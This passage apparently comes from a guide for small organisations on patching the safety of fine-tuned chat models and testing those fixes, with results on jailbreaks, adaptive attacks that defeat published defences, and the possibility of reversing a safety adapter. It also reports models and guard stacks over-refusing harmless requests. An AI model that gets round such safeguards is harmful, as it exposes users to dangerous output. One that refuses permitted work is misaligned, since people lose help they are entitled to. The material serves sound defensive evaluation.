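| Mistral-7B, harmful requests | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful requests | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

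With the prefix, two of the models were less toxic than the safer model they imitated, probably because training used only that model's least toxic replies. On a separate set of toxicity prompts, the prefix cut Llama-2-7B's failure rate from 84.2% to 5.8%. Scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed for the two Llama models, but Aya-23-8B's score fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

The short instruction is a weak baseline because a deployer would write a much more detailed one. Even this one-sentence instruction cut attack success on Llama-3-8B by more than half.

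The toxicity figures vary suspiciously between experiments. With the same kind of prefix, Llama-2-7B had a failure rate of 12.5% in the main test, 18.3% in another with only five replies per prompt, and 43% in a third with 25. More replies give a model more chances to fail, so the figures are unlikely to come from one prefix. If they come from separate training runs, a deployer who trains one prefix may get a much higher failure rate than the best one reported.

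More seriously, over-refusal could explain the perfect scores on harmful requests. Three kinds of jailbreak worked every time on the unpatched models and never on the patched ones, but Arif and colleagues don't report testing these prefixes on harmless requests that sound dangerous. They do report a measure of fluency, and on all three models the patched version's score matches the safer model's to four decimal places. Either both gave nearly identical refusals or somebody copied the numbers. A housing charity can't tell from these results whether a patched model would answer a tenant who wants to change the locks.

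The bias results have a similar weakness. In Llama-2-7B, the patch cut the share of sentences with a gendered word from 29% to 1%, while an instruction to be fair and unbiased lowered it only to 28%. The gap between the model's probabilities for male and female words shrank less, from 0.67 to 0.47 on a scale where 0 is balanced. In two published examples from Vicuna-7B, one prompt introduces a friend who likes grey and the other a friend who likes collecting. The patched model continues both with the same stock description of a sociable person who enjoys travelling, so it avoids gendered words there partly by ignoring the prompt.

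### Access, and the trouble with combining prefixes

Training uses only the safer model's replies, so text-only access to that model is enough. The safer model doesn't need to be related to the old one. When the prefix for Llama-2-7B was trained on replies from Aya-23 or Llama-3, the toxicity failure rate was lower than when the replies came from a safer Llama-2. Training the prefix does require the old model's weights, because the calculation works backwards through the whole model to find how each number in the prefix affects the reply. For Llama-2-7B, training used 1,079 examples and took about 1.7 hours on a professional graphics card.

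Loading the prefix requires less access, but the software has to accept embeddings as well as text. Most rented services don't, so their customers would need the host's help. The prefix also works only with the model it was trained for.

Combining prefixes works badly. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity prefix with a bias prefix on Llama-2-7B, every toxicity prompt failed again. Training a single prefix on toxicity and then on bias, with some toxicity examples mixed back in, gave a failure rate of 58%, compared with 43% for toxicity training alone. After a third round of training on harmful requests, the rate reached 85%. A deployer with several problems would do better to train on examples of all of them from the start, though the team didn't test that.

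### How an adapter compares

An adapter changes calculations throughout the model instead of adding to its input. The usual kind is LoRA, short for *low-rank adaptation*. For a frozen grid of weights $W$, it adds the product of two much thinner grids:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the change, and $r$, the *rank*, is the width of the thin grids. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, but $B$ and $A$ at rank 16 together have only 131,072.

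Arif and colleagues trained prefixes and LoRA adapters on the same toxicity data for Llama-2-7B.

| Patch | Trained numbers | Cut in toxicity | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.2 million | 69.2% | 2.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 69.2% | 22.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 73.1% | 24.0% |

The larger adapter reduced toxicity slightly more. A deployer can avoid its extra running time by adding $BA$ to the weights once, after which the model runs at its normal speed. Removing the adapter later then requires subtracting $BA$ or restoring the original weights, so the deployer should keep the original file.

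### How fine-tunes lose their refusals

If none of the fine-tuning examples contains a harmful request, the training doesn't penalise the model for refusing such requests less often. The experiments with Llama 3.1 8B showed that as few as 100 ordinary examples can remove many refusals. Harmful examples do more damage. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on 100 harmful examples, after which only 18% of its replies to a separate set of harmful requests were safe.

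Han and Takahashi looked for this damage in models that other people had made and published. They used documentation to shortlist from about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, then chose 12 derived from Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They tested these and the two parent models on 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, reserving about 40% of the prompts for the final scores. The benchmarks cover harmful requests, cyberattacks, harmless requests that can trigger refusals, and general knowledge. Scores again run from 0 to 100.

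| Average points lost, compared with the parent | Eight Llama derivatives | Four Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Safe replies to requests for help with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Answers to harmless requests | −2.6 | 20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.2 |

A negative number means the derivatives did better than their parent. The Qwen derivatives didn't lose safety on average. Their main fault was refusing many more harmless requests, so a patch that strengthens refusals would address the wrong problem.

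One of the eight "derivatives" in the Llama averages is the raw Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta released without the parent's safety training, rather than a fine-tune that lost its refusals. Without it, the average loss falls to 3.1 points for harmful requests and 0.6 points for cyberattacks. On harmful requests, the other seven range from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. They include a model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals, and Han and Takahashi don't present the group as a random sample. A deployer should expect some fine-tunes to be much less safe than their parents and others to be safer, and the documentation doesn't reliably show which.

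### Adding back the difference

Weight arithmetic tries to reverse the loss directly. RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria introduced in 2024, starts from an aligned parent and trains a copy of it to comply with harmful requests. Subtracting the unsafe copy's weights from the parent's gives a *safety vector*. The deployer then adds part of that vector to the fine-tune:

$$\delta = \theta_{\text{parent}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tune}} + \gamma\,\delta.$$

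Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the parent, 0.30 in the unsafe copy and 0.42 in the fine-tune. The parent's weight exceeds the unsafe copy's by 0.20, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ the repaired weight is $0.42 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.52$. RESTA does the same for every weight, so the safety vector is as large as the model. Someone also has to create a deliberately dangerous model and then secure or delete it.

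Han and Takahashi applied one safety vector to all eight Llama derivatives. Safe replies to harmful requests rose by a modest 5.9 points and answers to harmless requests rose by 1.6, while knowledge scores fell by only half a point.

RESTA failed on models with more severe damage. Li and colleagues tested it on versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on three harmful datasets. It raised the share of safe replies from 18% to 99% in the model trained on 100 harmful examples, but only from 10% to 15% in the one trained on 500. In the model trained on 1,000 examples from another dataset, the share fell from 11% to 8%. The examples also differed in kind, so their number may not fully explain the results. Deployers usually can't find out what data a stranger used to fine-tune a model, so they can't predict which result they will get.

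### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi's own patch uses a safety direction of the kind used in steering. They compute it once from the aligned parent and store it as a LoRA adapter of rank 1, which a deployer can attach to any fine-tune of that parent. If $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the change to a grid of weights is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W).$$

The patch amplifies the component of the layer's output along $v$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a score of 3.0 along $v$ becomes 3.6, −3.0 becomes −3.6, and 0 stays at 0. Plain steering pushes every message in the same direction by the same amount, while this patch pushes some messages toward refusal and others further from it. It has no effect on a layer whose output never has a component along $v$.

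The main version uses a separate direction for each layer and needs no training. Finding the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on a 2017 data-centre chip. The table shows the average change in each score. The "stronger version" applies a single direction to every layer with $\lambda = 1$.

| Fine-tunes | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
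| Llama-3.2-1B (eight) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (four) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, stronger version | +12.2 | +26.8 | −21.8 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (four) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (four) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

On the small Llama models, the patch raised the score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 that the derivatives had lost. Averaged over all four scores, the gain was 2.3 points, the same as RESTA's. RESTA did better on harmless requests, an advantage that matters more to a housing charity than to a service that gets many attacks.

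The stronger version made the Qwen derivatives far less likely to help with cyberattacks, but their score for answering harmless requests fell from 26.3 to 4.6. Even the milder version slightly lowered the average of the four scores on the largest models.

Part of the over-refusal comes from the choice of harmless prompts. The examples subtracted in the main version include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Han and Takahashi replaced all the harmless prompts with ordinary instructions for two fine-tuned models that had done badly. In one, the effect on harmless requests went from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 1.2. In the other, it went from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 4.5, though the gain on harmful requests shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. Two hand-picked models are too few to be conclusive, but the change takes almost no effort to try.

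Three of the Llama derivatives got worse overall with the patch, which the averages don't show. The judges are also unreliable. For the small models, using one language model as judge instead of the majority of three can turn the measured safety gain into a loss. The prompts used to find the directions came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so the patch may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

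Han and Takahashi state that they do not claim the patch resists adaptive attacks, in which an attacker keeps adjusting a prompt until it works on the patched model. They used fixed prompts and left automated jailbreaks such as GCG and PAIR to later work. An attacker with the weights could remove the adapter, or reverse its sign to weaken refusals. A tenant who can only type into a chat box can do neither, but can still try 50 versions of the same request.

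### One trained patch for many fine-tunes

TRACE also makes one patch for each parent model, but it trains the patch on increasingly damaged versions of the parent. Li and colleagues designed it for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The training repeats two steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the parent on a few harmful examples and a few ordinary tasks, without the patch.
2. Freeze that copy, attach the patch, and train only the patch to refuse harmful requests and still do ordinary tasks.

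The copy gets worse with each round, so the patch has to work across many levels of damage. The company adds the resulting LoRA adapter to each customer's fine-tune without further adjustment, which takes about half a second.

Li and colleagues tested the patches on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Some had been trained only on harmful examples, and others on a mix of harmful examples and examples of a useful task. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to a separate set of harmful requests.

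| Fine-tuning data | Llama, no patch | Llama, RESTA | Llama, TRACE | Qwen, no patch | Qwen, RESTA | Qwen, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 18 | 99 | 100 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 500 harmful examples | 10 | 15 | 100 | 5 | 3 | 100 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 11 | 8 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 100 |
| Conversation summaries and harmful examples | 11 | 13 | 100 | 2 | 30 | 98 |
| Database queries and harmful examples | 20 | 21 | 98 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
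| Maths problems and harmful examples | 12 | 21 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy on the useful tasks stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched models' accuracy. SafeDelta, which removes some of the changes made by fine-tuning, did about as well as TRACE on the mixed data but left most of the models trained only on harmful examples unsafe.

These are the best results for any patch that serves many fine-tunes, but they are less conclusive than they look. The accuracy tests again cover only plainly harmless tasks, and Li and colleagues made the fine-tunes themselves. The SafetyLock team had also made its own fine-tunes, and its method later did much worse on models made by other people. TRACE needs a test on public fine-tunes of the kind Han and Takahashi collected.

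### Adapters that never learned to refuse

Many people publish LoRA adapters instead of whole models. A small firm might download one for medicine and attach it to a base model that has never had safety training. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) studied this case with seven base models from four families, the largest with 72 billion weights. They trained adapters in eight professional subjects, with and without safety examples in the training data. Including the safety examples lowered the average attack success rate from 69.8% to 1.4%.

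That gap reflects missing refusal training rather than damage from fine-tuning, because the base models did not refuse to begin with. A publisher who trains an adapter on medical text alone, even harmless text, leaves that training out.

A deployer who downloads an adapter usually lacks the data to train it again. Arazzi and colleagues therefore built NeWTral, which changes the adapter's weights directly. It uses neural networks called *translators*, which train on pairs of adapters, one with safety data and one without, to turn the unsafe version into something close to the safe one. One translator makes cautious changes that preserve the adapter's expertise but leave more harmful replies. The other makes drastic changes that remove more of the harm but also much of the expertise. A small router mixes their outputs for each part of the adapter:

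$$W_{\text{repaired}} = (1 - g)\,T_{\text{cautious}}(W) + g\,T_{\text{drastic}}(W).$$

The router sets $g$, between 0 and 1, from simple statistics such as the average and spread of the weights in that part. $g$ was typically between 0.18 and 0.30, so the cautious translator contributed most of the result.

The mixture reduced average attack success from about 70% to 13%. Accuracy on harmless subject questions fell by 3.7 points on average, compared with 23.0 for the drastic translator alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success as judged by Llama Guard 3 fell from 66.9% to 7.2%, but accuracy fell by 8.8 points. Arazzi and colleagues also report that the method worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public hub. They don't claim that it protects against a publisher who knows the method and designs an adapter to defeat it.

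Each base model needs its own translators, trained on dozens of pairs of adapters. Once they are trained, repairing an adapter needs no data and adds no delay to replies. The method can't work on a fine-tune whose adapter has already been merged into the model, unless someone still has the original adapter.

Arazzi and colleagues found that the corrections for different subjects point in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.028, and conclude that no fixed correction can repair every adapter. TRACE's results seem to contradict this, since one patch repaired fine-tunes for summaries, database queries and maths. Both findings can be true, because the changes made by separately trained adapters may differ greatly even if another change would work for all of them. Li and colleagues also started from parent models that already refused, so their patch could restore that behaviour,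 whereas each adapter in Arazzi and colleagues' study had to introduce refusals from scratch.

### Matching the patch to the model

For an old model that never had good safety training, the best evidence supports training an adapter in the ordinary way, with safety examples mixed in. This produced the 1.4% attack success rate on base models that had not learned to refuse, and it lowered accuracy on subject questions by about 2.8 points. A deployer needs the weights, examples of safe replies and enough computing power to train a small adapter. A learned prefix is a lighter alternative that reduced toxicity in unmodified models. A safer model from any family can supply the examples, but the prefix's effect on harmless requests is still unknown.

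RESTA and the Safety Direction Adapter are poor choices for a model that was never aligned because both start from an aligned parent. If the maker released an aligned version, the deployer could usually run that instead. TRACE trains its patch on refusals, so it might work on a model that never learned to refuse, but Li and colleagues tested it only on models fine-tuned from aligned parents.

There are more options for a fine-tuned model that has lost its parent model's refusals. TRACE is the most promising if someone publishes a patch for that parent. RESTA and the Safety Direction Adapter are easier to make, but their gains on public fine-tunes are modest and uneven. NeWTral is the only one of these methods built for a separate adapter on a raw base model.

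Before patching a fine-tune, a deployer should ask whether it needs the fine-tune. In Han and Takahashi's tests, the four Llama-3.1-8B derivatives averaged 46.7 over the four scores without the patch and 47.3 with it, while their unmodified parent model scored 52.8. A fine-tune can still be worth keeping for skills that these benchmarks don't cover, but its owner should be able to show what those skills are.

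The housing charity is in this position. On fine-tunes of the same Llama model, the Safety Direction Adapter gained only 1.3 points on harmful requests, while answers to harmless requests fell by 4.4 points. Weight arithmetic would be awkward because the charity has only a compressed copy, and recompressing the repaired weights could make small corrections less exact. A patch to the weights might also affect the charity's legal duties. The charity should first send its 100 test requests to Meta's own chat version of the model, with the most important housing advice in the system prompt. If that version handles tenants' questions as well as the fine-tune does, the charity can switch to it and won't need a patch.

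## Checking that a fix works and keeps working

The housing charity used the same 100 test requests to edit the system prompt, choose the guard model's thresholds and compare models. Each time it kept the version with the best score, so part of that score may come from fitting those requests. A fair test needs *held-out* prompts, which nobody has used to train, choose or adjust the fix.

### A before-and-after test

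Suppose the charity wants to replace the volunteer's fine-tune with Meta's own chat version, a longer system prompt and a guard model. It should send the same held-out prompts to the old service and the new one, with all their filters switched on. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which service produced them.

| Prompts | Example at the charity | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Forging a landlord's reference | Usable help |
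| Harmless requests that look harmful | Changing the locks to keep out a violent former partner | A refusal or a block |
| Ordinary tasks | The deadline for contesting an eviction | A wrong or missing answer |
| The users' languages | All of the above in Somali | The same failures, counted separately for each language |
| Long conversations | A tenant who mentions suicide in the twelfth message | A failure at any point in the conversation |

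Many of the patch experiments left out harmless requests that look harmful, so the charity can't rely on their safety scores alone.

One answer per prompt isn't quite enough to test a fix, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority result over 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time. Making the model always pick its most likely token reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 tests this way in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), and 6.3% of the responses changed, because grouping the prompts differently slightly alters the arithmetic.

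The charity could send each prompt three times and count it as failed if any answer is unsafe. Under a majority vote, a prompt that gets a dangerous answer one time in three would usually pass, but a tenant who asks once could still get that answer.

Official guidance on these checks is still thin. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later draft meant to help organisations build their own tests.

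### What a clean result proves

Suppose the new service gives no unsafe answers to 300 held-out harmful requests. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5%. A true rate of about 1% is therefore still possible at the usual 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same limit. For the charity's original 50 harmful requests, the limit would be about 6%.

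Kaur (2026) uses this kind of calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to argue that clean results are good evidence about common failures but not about rare ones. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, while ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts. Kaur works at a security vendor's research lab, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

If a model receives four harmful requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean one unsafe answer every 25 days on average. That may be tolerable for rude replies but not for leaked case files, so the files should stay disconnected from the model even after a test finds no failures.

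The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real requests. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten trials than to 300. Similarly, 20 conversations of 15 messages each count as 20 trials, and if none of them fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. After 30 answers in Somali without a failure, the rate in that language could still be as high as 9.5%.

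### Comparing the same prompts before and after

Most fixes reduce failures without eliminating them. Suppose 100 of 500 answers were unsafe before the fix and 30 are unsafe afterwards. Because both services received the same prompts, the charity can compare their answers prompt by prompt.

| | Safe after the fix | Unsafe after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe before** | 390 | 10 |
| **Unsafe before** | 80 | 20 |

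The 410 prompts with the same result both times say nothing about whether the fix helped. If it had made no difference, each of the other 90 would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 80 to 10 is then about one in 100 trillion. *McNemar's test* approximates this calculation:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(80-10)^2}{80+10} \approx 54.4.$$

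A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the fix almost certainly reduced unsafe answers to requests of this kind.

The size of the improvement is more useful than the test result. The unsafe share fell from 20% to 6%, a drop of 14 percentage points. Using a formula in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), the standard error is

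$$\frac{\sqrt{90 - 70^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.018,$$

and the 95% interval runs from 10.5 to 17.5 points. The remaining failure rate has its own uncertainty. The exact method described in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it between about 4.1% and 8.5%.

Someone should still read the ten newly unsafe answers. They may be random variation, which the charity can check by running the old service twice and counting how many results change. But if eight of the ten are in Somali, the fix may have made the chatbot worse for Somali speakers while improving the total.

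Small tests often can't show whether a fix worked. Suppose the charity's 19 failures out of 50 fell to 12, with nine repaired and two newly unsafe. If the fix had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still happen 6.5% of the time, so the charity would need more prompts. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does these calculations. It uses the exact coin-toss method when fewer than 25 results have changed and the approximation otherwise.

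Testing several groups separately raises the chance of a false finding. If nothing has changed, testing five independent groups at a 5% threshold gives a 23% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 1%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used this correction for 45 comparisons between ten guard models, which lowered the threshold to about 0.1%.

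### When another model marks the answers

The charity can mark the test answers itself. Two services answering 200 prompts three times each produce 1,200 answers, which take less than seven hours to mark at 20 seconds each. Larger organisations usually use a language model, called a *judge*, to mark the answers. A judge can miss unsafe answers or flag safe ones, and either mistake can make a fix look much better or worse than it is.

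*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests, most of which were disguised by jailbreaks. On answers split evenly between harmful and harmless, many of the judges did little better than guessing. On some subjects the judges nearly all agreed and were consistently wrong, so using a panel of judges doesn't reliably fix the problem.

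The test was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the obvious refusals that make up most answers in an ordinary test. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, about 22%, although the text gives that percentage as the harmless share.

Other judges make different mistakes. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a steering method for models that accept audio, people checked 500 of the judge's labels. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 safe answers, often because their subject was dangerous, and had missed only three unsafe ones. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) erred in the other direction, missing 26 unsafe answers in a sample of 270. The paper reports this as a false negative rate of 9.6%, but that is a share of all the answers. Its other figures imply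 that the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

Some judges refuse to mark some answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main judge refused 240 times out of 8,003, and a second judge classed 167 of those answers as harmful. Counting the refusals as safe answers would have hidden many successful attacks. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, found a similar problem with a judge whose safety filter mainly blocked the cases that most needed assessing.

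A human-labelled sample makes it possible to correct the total. If $o$ is the share of answers the judge flags, $s$ the share of unsafe answers it catches and $f$ the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, the true unsafe share is approximately

$$\frac{o-f}{s-f}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an equivalent correction and give a method for calculating its uncertainty. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones. If it flags 20% of answers before the fix and 6% afterwards, the corrected shares of unsafe answers are 18.6% and 2.3%.

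But a fix can change the judge's error rates as well as the model's answers. A patched model might write longer refusals that mention the dangerous subject, causing the judge to wrongly flag 6% of its safe answers. The 6% of answers that the judge flags after the fix could then all be false alarms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of error rates fits both models in a comparison. People therefore need to label samples of the model's answers from both before and after the fix.

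### Why layers don't simply multiply

Suppose a patch lets 10% of harmful requests through and a filter misses 15%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the patch. If the filter's mistakes are independent of the patch's, it misses 15 of those 100, so 1.5% of all harmful requests get through both. But the same disguise may get a request past both. If the filter misses half of those 100, 50 requests get through, or 5% of the total.

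For two layers that face the same requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed add a term for shared failures to the simple product of the failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 when they are unrelated, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one layer's failures, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the example, $\sigma_1$ is 0.30 and $\sigma_2$ is about 0.36, so a correlation of only 0.33 raises the combined rate from 1.5% to 5%.

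They then tested six real layers of defence on Vicuna-7B, an old chatbot with weak safety training, using an automated attacker that adjusted its prompts to each defence. The layers were two checks for odd-looking text, two probes, a safety instruction, and a wrapper that sends the model altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. The best single layer let 65% of the attacks through. Results for the separate layers suggested that all six together would let 47% through, but the assembled system let 57% through.

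Adding a guard model made a much bigger difference, reducing successful attacks from 74% to 3% on its own. All seven layers together reduced them to 2%. But the guard alone left 26 of 100 harmless requests unanswered, and the full stack left 83 unanswered. Based on the results for each layer separately, the expected number was 60. Some layers change what the next layer receives, so the stack refused 23 requests that no single layer had refused.

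A deployer therefore has to test the whole system, then test it again with each layer removed in turn. Based on these figures, Vicuna's owner should keep the guard and drop the other six layers.

### Testers who adapt

A fixed test uses prompts written in advance, but determined attackers adapt. Evaluators therefore also use *red teams*, which are people or programs that look for ways past a particular defence.

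*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. The attackers knew each defence's design, adjusted to it and had a large budget, and they got past all 12. In the part of the study with human red-teamers, the red-teamers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack that didn't adjust to the defence succeeded in none.

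The gap is smaller in some other tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks meant to hijack agents. With Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. The team chose cases in which the models were already vulnerable, so the gap matters more than the rates.

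Even when a test uses adaptive attacks, the result depends on the attacking program. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, one guard model let through 3% of attacks. It let through 19% when a different program rewrote the prompts, even though that program had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

Few people will spend a research lab's budget on attacking a housing chatbot, so the charity could ask two people who didn't build the fix to spend an afternoon trying to break it. They would have ten forbidden outcomes to aim for and spend equal time on the old and new services. The comparison is important because, as Kaur points out, testers who can break safe and unsafe systems equally often provide no evidence about which kind they are testing. By contrast, if a campaign would succeed against 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign gives as much evidence as roughly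 4,400 prompts that produce no failures in a test for a failure rate of one in 1,000. Kaur's success rates are illustrative, and nobody knows what they would be for two volunteers.

The charity should add any attack that works to a permanent set of tests that it reruns. Once it has used those prompts to improve the chatbot, they are no longer held out, so the next full test needs new ones.

### Detecting drift in the filter

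*Drift* is a change in the messages a system receives that makes earlier test results less reliable. For example, after a new rental scam appears, the charity might receive messages unlike any its guard was trained on. Counting blocked messages may not reveal the problem, because the count leaves out harmful messages that get past the guard.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) proposed attaching two probes to a guard model. One estimates the chance that a "safe" label is wrong under the deployer's own policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" labels. If the estimate exceeds 50%, the software reverses the label. The method caught 70% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 had missed in one dataset and 35% in another. False alarms rose from 4.9% to 8.0% of safe items in the first dataset and fell from 4.1% to 2.6% in the second.

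The same estimates can reveal drift. The software counts how many labels look doubtful and raises an alarm if the count stays above its usual level, so nobody has to label new messages until the alarm goes off. To test this, Sandoval and Topcu added a new category of harmful material to normal traffic, raising its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new material had reached 11.5% of traffic.

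That would be late for the charity. At 2,000 messages a day, a campaign growing at this pace would reach 11.5% in under four days, and about 420 attack messages would have arrived by then. An increase from 20 harmful messages a day to 40 would raise their share from 1% to 2% and would probably go unnoticed. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no new material. A simpler monitor that tracked the guard's own scores detected all 100 campaigns, at a typical share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in those 90 runs. It may therefore suit a small organisation better.

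After an alarm, people label 300 recent items and use them to update the probes. The update passes if its rates of missed harm and false alarms on another 300 labelled items are both within five percentage points of the earlier standard. If it fails, people label more items, up to a fixed budget. This kept 79 of 100 simulated cases within the standard, typically using 600 labels, and the rest needed a fine-tuned guard. Calling all 79 repaired would overstate the result, since only 44 updates caught more unsafe items than the old probes did. With 300 items, the check could also be off by several percentage points.

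After each successful repair, the system treats the new mixture of messages as normal. In two of five longer trials, it eventually raised no alarm for a new kind of attack. A deployer should therefore set the lowest acceptable standard in advance and not lower it after each attack. All the experiments used English, single exchanges and simulated drift. The method also needs access to the guard's activations.

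### Records, rollback and repeat tests

The charity should keep a dated record of the chatbot's setup, because if the chatbot starts giving bad answers, the charity needs to know what changed. The record should list the model file and its hash, the system prompt, the patch, the guard and its policy, the thresholds, and the software that runs them. A line in a shared spreadsheet is enough.

A rollback should restore everything on that list together. Restoring only the model can make things worse, because the thresholds and patch may not work with it. The charity should keep complete copies of the last two working versions and practise restoring one before it urgently needs to.

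Any change to that record requires another test, even an update that is supposed only to make the model faster. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against its successor, Fable 5, but Fable 5's rate rose to 8.19% after a minor update. Fable 5 had appeared stronger partly because it refused to engage.

The charity could run a short set of 50 prompts after every change and the full test before a major one. A company that rents its model should also run the short set every week, because the host may change the model without notice.

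### Logs and sampled review

Investigating a bad answer requires a log, but a housing charity's log may contain tenants' debts, illnesses and accounts of violence. For most messages, the charity can store only the time, the version, the guard's score and the action taken. It might keep the text of flagged messages and of a small random sample for 30 days, remove names where possible, and let only two staff members read it. The charity should tell tenants that staff may read their messages.

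If the chatbot gave the wrong eviction deadline for six weeks, the charity would want to find everyone who received it, but with such short storage it would already have deleted most of those replies. The charity could keep replies about court dates longer than the rest, with a contact number for each tenant.

Staff also need to review messages that the guard didn't flag. At the middle threshold from the earlier false-alarm calculation, about 1,943 messages a day go unflagged, and three of them are harmful. A random sample of 20 a day would find a harmful one roughly every 32 days. Two of the three score between the low and middle thresholds, along with 118 harmless messages. Sampling 20 a day from that group would find a harmful one about every three days. The charity needs both samples because the guard can give a harmful message a very low score, and only the random sample could include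 it.

### Incidents and switching the model off

When something serious happens, one named person should be able to stop the chatbot without calling a meeting, and someone else should have the password in case that person is away. Staff should then save the relevant logs and version record, contact the affected tenants, and restore a safe version or find another way to answer people. After that, they should add the failure to the repeat tests.

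The charity should write down its stopping conditions before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad week. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), a position paper, argues more generally that permission to deploy AI in sensitive areas should depend on continued monitoring and be revocable. The charity's conditions might look like this:

| What happens | What the charity does |
|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals one tenant's details to another | Switches it off the same day |
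| It gives a wrong court deadline | Sends all questions about courts to staff until the corrected version passes its tests |
| Two dangerous replies turn up in a random sample of 100 in one week | Switches it off and investigates |
| The new version blocks more urgent messages than the old one did | Restores the old version, if that one is safe enough |
| Nobody has reviewed any messages for two weeks | Replaces the chatbot with standard answers and a phone number |
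| The six-month limit passes without a tested replacement | Switches it off |

Numerical conditions need checking against the sample size. If 3% of replies were dangerous, the rule about two in 100 would switch the chatbot off within a week about 80% of the time. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, the rule would still switch it off in about 0.5% of weeks, which gives a 21% chance of at least one shutdown over a year. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses this problem by setting an error budget for each deployment, with a guarantee that has to hold at every check and not just on average. The charity can accept an occasional unnecessary shutdown, as long as tenants can still reach a person when the chatbot is off.

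## What small organisations lack and what they can afford

Somebody has to run the tests, read the logs and answer the alerts, and the charity's 12 staff already have other jobs. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many small organisations are short of expertise and time. Their findings differ on how important money is.

### What the surveys found

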